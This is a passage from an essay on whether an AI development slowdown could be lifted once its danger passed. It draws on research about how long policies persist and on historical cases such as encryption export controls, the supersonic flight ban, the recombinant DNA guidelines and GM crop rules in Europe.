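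Heninger's other examples include geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which is not explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented much of even the research. Regulators have made it very hard to test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. No country openly has a biological weapons program, although the Soviet Union secretly kept one after signing the treaty against them. Heninger also doubts that banned research simply moves abroad, because innovation tends to happen in a few places that are hard to reproduce. A long pause in AI would send investors and researchers into other fields, which would slow the improvement of algorithms too.

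He does not think such restraint happens by default, since the bans that worked took a concerted effort. Most of his evidence concerns halts of about fifty years, which he considers useful for thinking about a hundred-year pause but much less useful for a thousand-year one. His examples cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because he chose technologies that people had resisted.

If Heninger is right, a slowdown is much more feasible than its critics think, but also harder to reverse than many of its supporters think. Unlike a police state, a licensing office is inexpensive to run and gives people little reason to rebel, and most would never know what they were missing. The restrictions that societies can keep for fifty years without much trouble are therefore the ones they are least likely to lift promptly. An advocate who cites these examples to show that a slowdown can work cannot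 also assume that governments would lift it within a few years of the danger passing.

In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander was unsure whether an AI pause could last for decades. He thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, and judging by the technology, he thought a pause could not last that long. But he was struck by how effectively California had prevented house building without a police state, and history led him to answer "maybe". Barnett replied that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, while an American ban on AI achieves little if someone can train the same system in Switzerland. That is a good reason to expect AI restrictions to leak more than housing rules do, but it is less reassuring for people in a country that keeps its restrictions anyway.

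### Reversible in principle and reversed in practice

A restriction is reversible in principle if nothing physically prevents people from ending it, but it ends only when someone with the power to end it does so. Nearly every slowdown would be reversible in principle and extinction would not, which is the most secure part of the asymmetry argument. People could still lift a slowdown after a century of needless restriction. But the argument also depends on the reversal happening within a reasonable time.

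Supporters of a slowdown set conditions for lifting it that would probably take a long time to meet. Scher and colleagues mention a research field with a record, built over years, of solving problems in controlling AI, a consensus that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. They add that leaders may want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology. If that meant editing the genes of embryos, the first of these researchers would not start work for more than twenty years. In *Deconfusing pauses*, one participant said a moratorium of years or decades would be valuable only if it was eventually lifted, while another was moving closer to supporting one with no end date.

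Lifting a slowdown after decades would not bring back the people who died during it. About 170,000 people die every day, a figure Bostrom uses in his case against long delays. That is some 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, which is the most generous assumption possible, a slowdown saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points for each year it lasts. That is about 7.5 points for a ten-year slowdown and more than 22 for a thirty-year one.

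Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent could accept either of these. If the risk is only 5 percent, a seven-year delay already causes more deaths than it could prevent. People are right to weigh the deaths from delay against the risk avoided, which is the usual reply to those who point out these deaths. But a year of delay after the danger has gone causes as many deaths as an earlier year and avoids no risk, so anyone deciding whether to begin a slowdown should also count the needless years they expect it to last.

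The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this kind of accounting in *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, because it leaves out future generations, whom he and many other people care about. He also doubts that it describes what people alive today want. He expects that most of them, if offered the prospect of living to 1,000 in exchange for a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, would find even a 1 percent chance outrageous. Bostrom had said that he was leaving future generations for later work, but Häggström thinks this does not excuse him, since politicians might treat the results as advice.

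Häggström also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for everyone's consent, because that would amount to a prohibition. Even requiring a majority would make a slowdown hard to lift. No institution could currently hold such a vote, and people who had grown used to living without superintelligence might vote against it however safe it had become.

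## How often laws are undone at all

People who expect an AI slowdown to become permanent and people who expect it to collapse disagree first of all about how often governments undo their own decisions, which researchers can count. The most careful count comes from Zach Freitas-Groff, who presented it in 2023 while an economist at Stanford University. He traced what happened to more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900.

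### A century of close votes

Counting how many old laws are still in force would not show whether the original votes made any difference. A state that adopts a policy is usually one whose people like it, and they may go on liking it, so the law might be in force a century later even if the original vote had gone the other way.

Freitas-Groff got around this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. He used referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. An electorate that gives a measure 50.4 percent of the vote hardly differs from one that gives it 49.6 percent, and chance events such as rain in one county might have changed which measure became law. Across hundreds of such votes, the places where a measure just passed and the places where it just failed should be alike, on average, in everything except the outcome.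 If their laws still differ decades later, the vote must be the cause.

Right after the vote, the gap between the share of narrowly passed policies in force and the share of narrowly failed ones is 100 percentage points by definition. It shrinks over the following years and decades, largely because many states that narrowly rejected a policy adopt it later, and then levels off. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrowly passed policies are in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, the effect of passing is more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 or even 100 years. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries show a similar pattern.

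Campaigners who lose a vote often win later. Using the same design on local votes about land conservation, Gill and Lang (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure later passed about 0.28 more measures than those that narrowly approved one. A campaign to lift an AI restriction could likewise lose a close vote and win a later one. Since a referendum can remove a rule as well as create one, a narrow decision to lift a restriction should also tend to last.

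If 80 percent of policies survive a century, the annual chance of a policy being lifted averages about 0.2 percent, which would mean a typical wait of more than 400 years. But this average covers both laws that have lost their reason and laws that people still want, so it is weaker evidence against the asymmetry argument than it first appears. If a fifth of the policies had lost their reason during the century, and every state had repealed each of them immediately, 80 percent would still be in force.

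The comparison with the failed policies is harder to dismiss. If laws followed what people currently want, two groups of similar states should have ended up with similar laws, but they did not. Either many states have kept policies they would no longer choose, or many still lack policies they would now welcome. According to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRISS's short account of the research, the result implies that many policies are out of line with social welfare. But the data cannot show how much of the gap comes from unwanted laws that nobody repealed, which is the failure that matters for a pause, and how much comes from wanted laws that nobody passed.

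When Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of the original vote grew, because legislatures often repeal obsolete laws. This suggests that lawmakers repeal laws more readily once the reason for them has gone. But an obsolete law usually no longer restrains anyone, so repealing it upsets nobody. A ban on a technology that had turned out to be safe would still restrict people, and it would probably still have defenders.

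### What happens when people stop paying attention

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that an issue tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. Repeal requires someone to pursue it, and usually nobody does. He found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build their own support over time. That counts against Coate and Morris's idea that firms adapt to a policy and then defend it, at least as a general account of why laws last.

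The pattern looks much the same across topics, political leanings and levels of importance, whether he judged importance on a five-point scale or by official forecasts of a policy's cost. But he found somewhat less persistence for policies that affected many people directly or got a lot of news coverage before the election season.

That evidence suggests an AI restriction would be less durable than most laws, since few subjects get more coverage. However, the difference Freitas-Groff found was modest, and attention makes a restriction easier to impose again as well as easier to lift. The attention might also fade, because much of the news about AI is about new models, and a pause that worked would leave less to report. After ten years, the restriction could get as little attention as any other licensing law, and Freitas-Groff's results would then apply to it most directly.

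Policies that legislators can adjust by degrees also persist less. When he looked at Congress, he found that proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw something similar with taxes. A cap on the computing power used to train a model resembles a tax rate, because officials can raise it a little without admitting that the cap was a mistake, and can lower it just as easily. An outright ban on superintelligence gives them much less to bargain over, so it should be more like the policies that persisted.

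Governments might impose an AI slowdown after a frightening accident, with nearly everyone in favor, rather than by a close vote. In a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55 percent support and found that passing them made about a quarter less difference after 100 years. The vote matters less because such policies would probably have passed eventually anyway, not because they are easier to repeal. In states that require a supermajority, repeal was if anything slightly rarer, although the numbers are small and a supermajority rule also makes repeal harder.

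The study's biggest limitation for the AI question is that hardly any of these policies held back a technology. The sample also has too few votes on any one subject to show whether, say, pollution rules behave differently from the rest. And an AI restriction could become pointless if China ignored it, which is not true of a state's law on term limits. Freitas-Groff suspects that political repeal is so rare that technological change may be the more important way for a policy to stop mattering. This seems likely to happen sooner to AI restrictions than to most policies, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would steadily undermine them.

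### What Congress repeals

An AI slowdown in the United States might well take the form of a federal statute, and Congress rarely repeals important statutes outright. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and reference works for every major repeal between 1877 and 2012 and found 89, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. The political scientist David Mayhew counted about 12 important laws per two-year Congress between 1947 and 1990. That would make roughly one major repeal for every nine major laws, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two lists cover different periods and use different tests of importance.

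It also understates how often laws are undone, because courts strike some down, Congress stops funding others, and some expire. Later amendments can also change what a law does without repealing it.

The timing of repeal depended mostly on party politics. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), a summary for general readers by Ragusa and Birkhead, describes how they estimated what shortens the life of a law using survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live. Repeal was most likely when a united party returned to power after a long time in the minority. The model implies that when Republicans returned in 1995, an extra standard deviation of unity (a large but not extraordinary difference) roughly tripled the probability of repeal. Extra unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

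A law can therefore stay in force for decades after the reason for it has faded, until the right majority repeals it. The Glass-Steagall rules separating ordinary banks from investment banks lasted from 1933 until one of those Republican Congresses repealed them in 1999. People still disagree about whether the reason for the rules had faded, particularly since the financial crisis of 2008.

Wartime laws are the exception, as Congress often repealed them soon after the war ended. Everyone could see when the reason for them had disappeared, so nobody had to prove that the danger had passed. AI safety is unlikely to have such a clear endpoint. The nearest equivalent would be a condition for lifting restrictions that was so precise that both sides had to agree when developers had met it.

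Amendment follows a somewhat different pattern. Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) found that later Congresses were more likely to amend a law if a politically diverse coalition had written it, for instance under divided government. Strong, unified coalitions were better able to make their choices last. Berry, Burden and Howell, who followed federal domestic programs created from the 1970s onward, found that Congress was more likely to end or shrink a program once the partisan makeup of Congress had shifted away from what it was when the program was created. This is at least evidence that federal programs do end, though spending programs are not restrictions.

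These studies have mixed implications for an AI restriction passed by a frightened Congress with votes from both parties. Congress would probably amend the law early, because so many of its supporters would have wanted something else, though the amendments could tighten it as easily as loosen it. Full repeal might never become a priority for anyone, because neither party would have spent years in opposition promising it.

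Even a party that promises to repeal a law can fail to do so. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's health insurance law, before they won both chambers and the White House. According to Ragusa and Birkhead's book *Congress in Reverse* (2020), they then failed in 2017 to repeal the bulk of it. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) counts this among only three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure. Another was the unions' long campaign against a clause of the 1947 Taft-Hartley Act that lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which stop employers and unions from making union dues a condition of employment. Nine Democratic platforms between 1948 and 1980 called for repealing all or part of the act, but the clause is still law.

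Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded, and Prohibition is also the law that most resembles an AI pause. Its repeal gave people back something the government had forbidden, which is much easier to campaign for than taking insurance away from people who had it, as repealing the health law would have done. State action also helped. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, other states followed, and eleven more voted against Prohibition in referendums in 1932, a year before national repeal. Mississippi, however, kept its state ban until 1966.

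However, drinkers in 1932 knew what they were missing, unlike people living under an AI pause, and many had kept drinking. One success in three attempts is also not a reliable estimate of how often repeal drives succeed, because Mayhew and Yan chose the drives for their fame. Their list would not include a repeal that passed without a fight.

### The restrictions that nobody remembers

The same problem affects nearly every list of cases in the AI debate. If governments adopted ten restrictions a year, nine lasting one year and one lasting fifty, then after half a century 59 restrictions would be in force, and 50 of them, or 85 percent, would be the long-lasting kind. Yet 90 percent of all the restrictions adopted would have lasted only a year. Those short-lived restrictions are also harder to find later, because they leave little record except old newspaper stories.

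The famous cases can also understate how often restrictions last. A technology that regulators discourage early enough may never get a name, and nobody writes the history of products that companies quietly dropped. De facto bans are easy to miss for the same reason. The famous cases are therefore a poor way to estimate the true record, which may not be more reassuring than they suggest.

Freitas-Groff's study largely avoids this problem because it starts with votes and follows them forward, instead of starting with outcomes that people happen to remember. The ideal study of technology would do the same, taking every safety restriction that governments adopted in, say, 1970 and recording when experts came to think the danger small and when the restriction ended. Nobody seems to have done this. A weaker check is to compare restrictions that seldom come up in arguments about pausing AI with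 those that often do.

### Strong encryption

For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Companies needed a license to sell it abroad, and the government readily granted one only for software with short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The usual limit for exports was 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long to search.

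The limit was meant to let American intelligence agencies go on reading foreign messages, but it soon became embarrassing. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days using computers at his research institute. The following year President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

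By then American software companies were losing sales. Researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. A federal appeals court had ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case. More than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the government gave way and let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

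The US relaxed its export controls on encryption less than ten years after the first serious commercial fights over them, which makes this one of the quicker endings. It did so because the controls no longer kept encryption out of foreign hands and were costing a rich industry money. The original reason for them had not faded, since strong encryption still hides messages from intelligence agencies, as the FBI has complained ever since. The case is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure can end a restriction on software, but no evidence that governments notice when a danger has gone.

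In 2015, fifteen years after the rule requiring weak keys ended, security researchers discovered that an attacker could still make many browsers and web servers use the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them. Around a third of the secure websites the researchers scanned were vulnerable.

### Supersonic flight over land

The American ban on civil supersonic flight lasted much longer. In 1964 the government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing 1,253 sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents told interviewers they could never learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land because people had complained about noise in surveys, as Maharishi (2026) explains in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*.

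The FAA's rule was a speed limit, so even a silent supersonic aircraft would break it. For about thirty years this hardly mattered, because every supersonic aircraft made a boom. In 2003 NASA and its partners flew a fighter jet with a reshaped nose and measured a softer boom. In January 2025 the company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound and reported that no boom had reached the ground. Its method works only at modest supersonic speeds and depends on the weather, so the reason for the ban has faded only for some aircraft. Although the restriction looks 53 years old, it had outlived its reason by perhaps two decades, counting from 2003, or by hardly any time, counting from 2025.

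The long quiet in between fits Freitas-Groff's account of falling attention. Boeing had abandoned its supersonic airliner in 1971, after Congress stopped paying for it, so no American manufacturer had a finished product that the ban kept off the market. Software companies could point to the sales they lost every month to foreign competitors. Aircraft makers had no lost sales to point to because they had no supersonic airliner to sell, and the ban was one reason for that. If nearly all forgotten restrictions were short, this one should have been short too. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that the record would still include long restrictions after correcting for the bias toward famous cases.

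Even a president who wants a restriction gone cannot end it at once. In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight within 180 days. The agency took its first major step more than a year later, on June 30, 2026, when it proposed interim noise standards, as Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*. The order calls for final standards by mid-2027. The old rule was still in force in late July, when King (2026) wrote *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*. Part of the delay comes from the FAA's choice in 1973 to limit speed rather than noise. To replace that rule with a noise limit, officials have to decide how loud is too loud, which the original ban did not require.

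## Recombinant DNA: a restriction loosened by evidence

The history of recombinant DNA shows what can happen when researchers find that a danger is small, which the histories of encryption and supersonic flight do not. It is the best reason to think that such a finding would end an AI slowdown. People who expect a slowdown to become permanent doubt this, since officials can always ask for more evidence. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 because they feared creating new diseases. By 1981 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, had exempted the most common kind of experiment from its rules.

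Barnett correctly lists the 1974 halt among the moratoriums that ended quickly, but the usual account leaves out that NIH replaced it with guidelines still in force half a century later.

### The halt and its lifting condition

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from other sources to DNA from a virus that can cause tumors. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that the tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he postponed further work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National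 Academy of Sciences to investigate the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to do so.

In July 1974 Berg and a committee of colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* and other journals. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments it thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The request had no legal force, but everyone honored it.

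The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods to stop the new molecules from spreading (later quoted in full by Talbot, an NIH official, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). The second option made the halt much easier to end. When about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975, seven months after the letter, they knew little more about the hazards than they had in July. But they could agree on precautions, so most of them favored resuming most of the experiments. The biologists had set themselves an easier test than the proof of safety that worries Barnett, because they needed to show only that a laboratory could contain what it made.

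### The guidelines of 1976

In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment from P1 to P4. P1 was the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for certain procedures. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward so that microbes would not drift out. Scientists in a P4 laboratory worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

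The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using microbes that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Researchers usually used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that biologists had been growing since 1922 and that does poorly in the human gut. The lowest level, EK1, required only ordinary K-12. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required them to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. NIH prohibited a few experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

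These rules bound only institutions that received NIH money for such research, and the worst penalty was losing that money. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same rules on the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

Before 1974, biologists needed no permission to do this work, so they were under tighter control after the halt ended than before it began. Higgs's account of emergencies would predict much the same. Because the halt ended before much evidence had come in, what happened to the guidelines is a better test of whether evidence can lift a restriction.

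### Seven months in Cambridge

The guidelines did not satisfy the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA. In July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and decided to set up a citizens' board to study the question. The moratorium was extended to six months. In January 1977 Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked for another 90 days, and the council compromised on 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

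Until then, the halt had looked like the kind of temporary pause that governments keep extending. It ended because the board answered a definite question from the council. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA before, so opponents could hardly accuse them of protecting their own research. After 75 hours of testimony, they concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recalls that the council adopted nearly all of their recommendations in February 1977, and that even Vellucci voted in favor.

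Cambridge kept its additions, which included safety training for laboratory workers and a seat for technicians on each institution's review committee, according to the National Library of Medicine. In 1980 the council revived the board to consider commercial manufacturing, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), as posted by the health department, still provides for a local biosafety committee. These rules did not keep the biotechnology industry away, and Kendall Square became one of its main centers worldwide. Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate with leading to the boom, though the companies probably came mostly for the universities.

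### What changed minds

Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, thought it was clear within six months of the guidelines' appearance that they needed revision (*A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). He partly blamed the fact that molecular biologists had written the rules without enough advice from specialists in infection, who knew better how unlikely the *E. coli* strain K-12 was to start an epidemic.

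NIH brought such specialists together at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that nobody could turn it into a pathogen by inserting recombinant DNA. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium must be able to establish itself in the body, resist the immune system, do damage and spread to other people. K-12 had lost much of its ability to do these things during its decades in the laboratory, and one added gene would not restore it. Much of this was already known, and the case for strict rules weakened in part because NIH finally consulted the specialists who knew it.

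Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned a more direct test. They would put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and see whether mice exposed to the bacteria caught the virus. An opponent sued to block the experiment in May 1977, but a federal court refused to stop it in March 1978. The results appeared in *Science* a year later and were mostly reassuring. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself. Critics found this more troubling than NIH did.

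By 1983 researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that no actual hazard had come to light. Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that scientists had done between 100,000 and a million experiments without "a sniffle", according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*.

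A clean record of that size rules out some dangers, but not very rare ones. Suppose there were 100,000 identical experiments and people would have noticed any illness. If each experiment had carried a 3 in 100,000 risk of causing illness, the chance of at least one case would have been about 95 percent, so the true risk was probably lower. But if each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic, all 100,000 would most likely have passed without one. People could dismiss that risk only by relying on the Falmouth argument about what K-12 can and cannot do.

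Researchers could build this record because the guidelines let most of the work continue. Nobody had comparable experience with the experiments NIH had prohibited.

### The steps of relaxation

The first relaxation came eighteen months after the Falmouth meeting. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up in 1974 at the suggestion of Berg's group, proposed a complete revision in September 1977. NIH then held a two-day hearing, consulted specialists on viruses and plant diseases, wrote an environmental assessment, mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people and took part in a second hearing. In 1976 NIH had promised to revise the guidelines often but had not set out a procedure for doing so, and opponents focused their attacks on procedure. Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science expanded.

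The revision took effect in January 1979. NIH lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest from the guidelines. It also lifted its bans, although several of the formerly banned experiments still needed its approval. Just as important, it adopted a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting of the advisory committee. The committee would discuss it in public and vote, and an NIH official would make the final decision. Fredrickson noted that NIH could even use the procedure to eliminate the guidelines once nobody needed them. Between April 1979 and August 1982, NIH announced changes thirteen times.

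*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main steps. In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, which was used in about 80 percent of all studies, and stopped asking many researchers to submit details of their work. It relaxed the rules for other microbes that November. By April 1981 scientists could do an estimated 80 to 85 percent of experiments at the lowest containment levels and 97 percent without NIH's approval, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

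In July 1981 NIH exempted work with K-12 and a few other microbes from the guidelines. Representatives of the local biosafety committees, which applied the guidelines, had written to ask for changes. NIH trimmed the remaining requirements in 1982, and by the mid-1980s nearly 90 percent of experiments were exempt.

K-12 was exempted four years after the Falmouth consensus. If every restriction loosened in stages and ended about four years after the reason for it faded, history would give little reason to doubt the asymmetry argument.

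### Why nobody abolished the guidelines

In April 1981 the advisory committee considered going much further. Two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had met with Berg and other scientists in 1974 to plan the moratorium. The committee referred the idea to a working group, which did not think the guidelines should be voluntary. Baltimore offered a compromise in September, and in December NIH published two rival plans for comment. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for the plan by Susan Gottesman, who led the working group. Her plan simplified the guidelines but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

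The Office of Technology Assessment had already explained why someone who thought the danger small might still want to keep the rules. By then they burdened hardly anyone. In 1980 NIH spent about $500,000 on administering them and employed six people full-time for the work. A few experiments still worried scientists. And if NIH withdrew, states and cities might start regulating again, as several already had. Researchers who remembered Cambridge could reasonably prefer one mild national rulebook to a dozen local ones. People may therefore defend a restriction that has become easy to follow because they fear something worse would replace it.

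As its original work shrank, the committee took up gene therapy during the 1980s, in which doctors put new genes into a patient's cells. It reviewed the first approved trial before treatment began in 1990. The Food and Drug Administration also reviewed such trials, and in 1996 NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approvals to the FDA (NIH 1997). After objections, NIH kept the committee as an adviser without the power to approve trials. In 1999 an 18-year-old named Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, and there was little talk of abolishing the committee for some years afterward. In 2019, 44 years after the moratorium ended, NIH stopped the committee's review of individual trials, renamed it, and gave it a general brief to advise on emerging biotechnologies.

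The guidelines also kept growing in places. In 2024 NIH added containment rules for organisms with gene drives, which can spread a chosen gene through a wild population (NIH, 2024). The following year it began requiring institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

NIH may soon replace the guidelines. It launched a "biosafety modernization" in September 2025 and published a draft policy in August 2026 (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The draft would cover every biological hazard in the laboratory, including germs that nobody has modified. In June, NIH (2026) planned to publish the final version in the fall, but it appears not to have done so by early December, so the old guidelines still apply.

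The draft would loosen some rules and tighten others. One member of a biosafety committee could approve low-risk work on the committee's behalf, and the policy would not cover genetically modified plants. But institutions would have to post their incident reports online and get NIH's approval for a written safety assurance every four years, according to NIH's table of the changes (2026).

The draft might bring back some review of the work that NIH exempted in 1981. It lists genetically modified microbes from the lowest risk group, which includes K-12, among those that need a committee member's approval. Whether review returns would depend largely on how NIH interprets another clause, which limits the policy to research with a known or potential risk to human health.

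### Evidence, interests and the form of the rules

NIH could relax the guidelines so often partly because they were never a statute. Congress came fairly close to making them one. Talbot counted 16 bills on recombinant DNA introduced in 1977, while Fredrickson counted 12 in that Congress as a whole. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and at least one would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risks. Edward Kennedy's Senate bill and a House bill both got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Scientists had lobbied hard against them, and Fredrickson recalled that enthusiasm in Congress cooled steadily through 1977 and 1978. If a law had fixed the containment levels, every change would have needed another law, which Congress seldom finds time to pass.

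But the guidelines hardly changed for two and a half years, even though they were not a statute. NIH relaxed them faster after it gave itself a procedure for revising them. A statute could have included such a procedure too, so who writes a rule may matter less than whether somebody has clear authority to amend it.

It also mattered that the biologists who had asked for the restriction were the people it held back. They knew which experiments they were missing, unlike the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, who cannot tell whether a change would help them. When they said that the alarm they had raised was exaggerated, they were easier to believe than a company would have been. But they did not decide alone. At the end of 1978 the government enlarged the advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar matters,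 and the committee continued to relax the rules.

Commercial pressure explains less of the first relaxation than of the later ones. The committee drafted its revision in 1977, before any company had a product to sell. In 1978 Genentech, a young company, announced that bacteria had produced human insulin, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered microbes. The big exemptions came after both events. But the guidelines never bound private companies, so companies had less to gain from loosening them.

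American scientists and politicians also worried about losing their lead. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to work on the human insulin gene in a P4 laboratory. By the mid-1980s Senator Al Gore was warning of serious competition, and a Monsanto executive said he did not want American farmers buying engineered seed from Japan or Europe. But both men spoke of the United States as the leader, so the loss they feared had not yet happened.

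Some people thought interests like these had decided everything. At a city council hearing in 1981, residents of Boston's Mission Hill called Harvard's researchers "puppets of the profit motive", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Residents Blast DNA Research*. The historian Susan Wright made a scholarly case for this view in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that scientists who wanted to get on with their work, and later companies that hoped to profit from it, shaped the consensus on safety. In her account, the meetings that produced this consensus, including the one at Falmouth, narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which left less attention for the risks to laboratory workers or the chance that K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

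The dates give her some support. The advisory committee proposed its revision three months after Falmouth, while the full proceedings of the meeting did not appear until May 1978. The mouse experiments came out two months after the first relaxation took effect, and NIH did not settle on a program for assessing risks until that September. Expert judgment, not new experiments, was mostly what persuaded officials in 1978.

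Other facts are harder to explain by interests alone. NIH loosened the rules furthest for K-12, the organism its experts knew best, and kept special review for genes that make potent toxins. The voluntary code failed in 1982, even though biotechnology was attracting heavy investment and the Reagan administration was trying to cut regulation everywhere. Wright's account is probably best read as explaining why people pushed NIH to act on the evidence. Thousands of biologists were waiting to do their experiments, whereas no manufacturer had a quiet supersonic airliner ready to fly.

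Outdoor tests of modified organisms suggest that demand alone is not enough to loosen a restriction. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. Researchers and companies were as eager for such tests as they had been to clone genes in K-12. But as an NIH official pointed out, outdoor releases would involve dozens of organisms in dozens of settings. The evidence about K-12, a single weak laboratory strain, was of little use in judging them.

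A public interest group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued because NIH had not written an environmental impact statement, and a federal judge blocked the test. In the 1978 case over the mouse experiment, NIH had produced such a statement, and the court found that the agency had taken a "hard look" at the consequences. The slow procedure frustrated biologists in those years, but it also made their work difficult to stop in court. The frost bacteria did not reach a California potato field until April 1987, nearly four years after NIH approved the test.

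## Genetically modified crops in Europe: a restriction bypassed and not repealed

Outdoor releases delayed American companies for a few years, but in Europe they led to a restriction that has lasted for decades. In 1990 the European Community (later the European Union) passed its first law on releasing genetically modified (GM) organisms. Most of the crops at issue carry a gene from another species, often a bacterium, that breeders could not have introduced by crossing plants. Scientific reviews have repeatedly found approved GM crops about as safe as other crops, yet European farmers grow only one, a maize approved in 1998. In June 2026 the EU exempted many plants made with newer methods from most of its GM rules, but left the rules for the older kind of GM crop unchanged.

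### How approvals stalled

GM food reached Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. That autumn, ships brought American soybeans that mixed GM and ordinary beans without a label. The EU approved a few more products and then stopped in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

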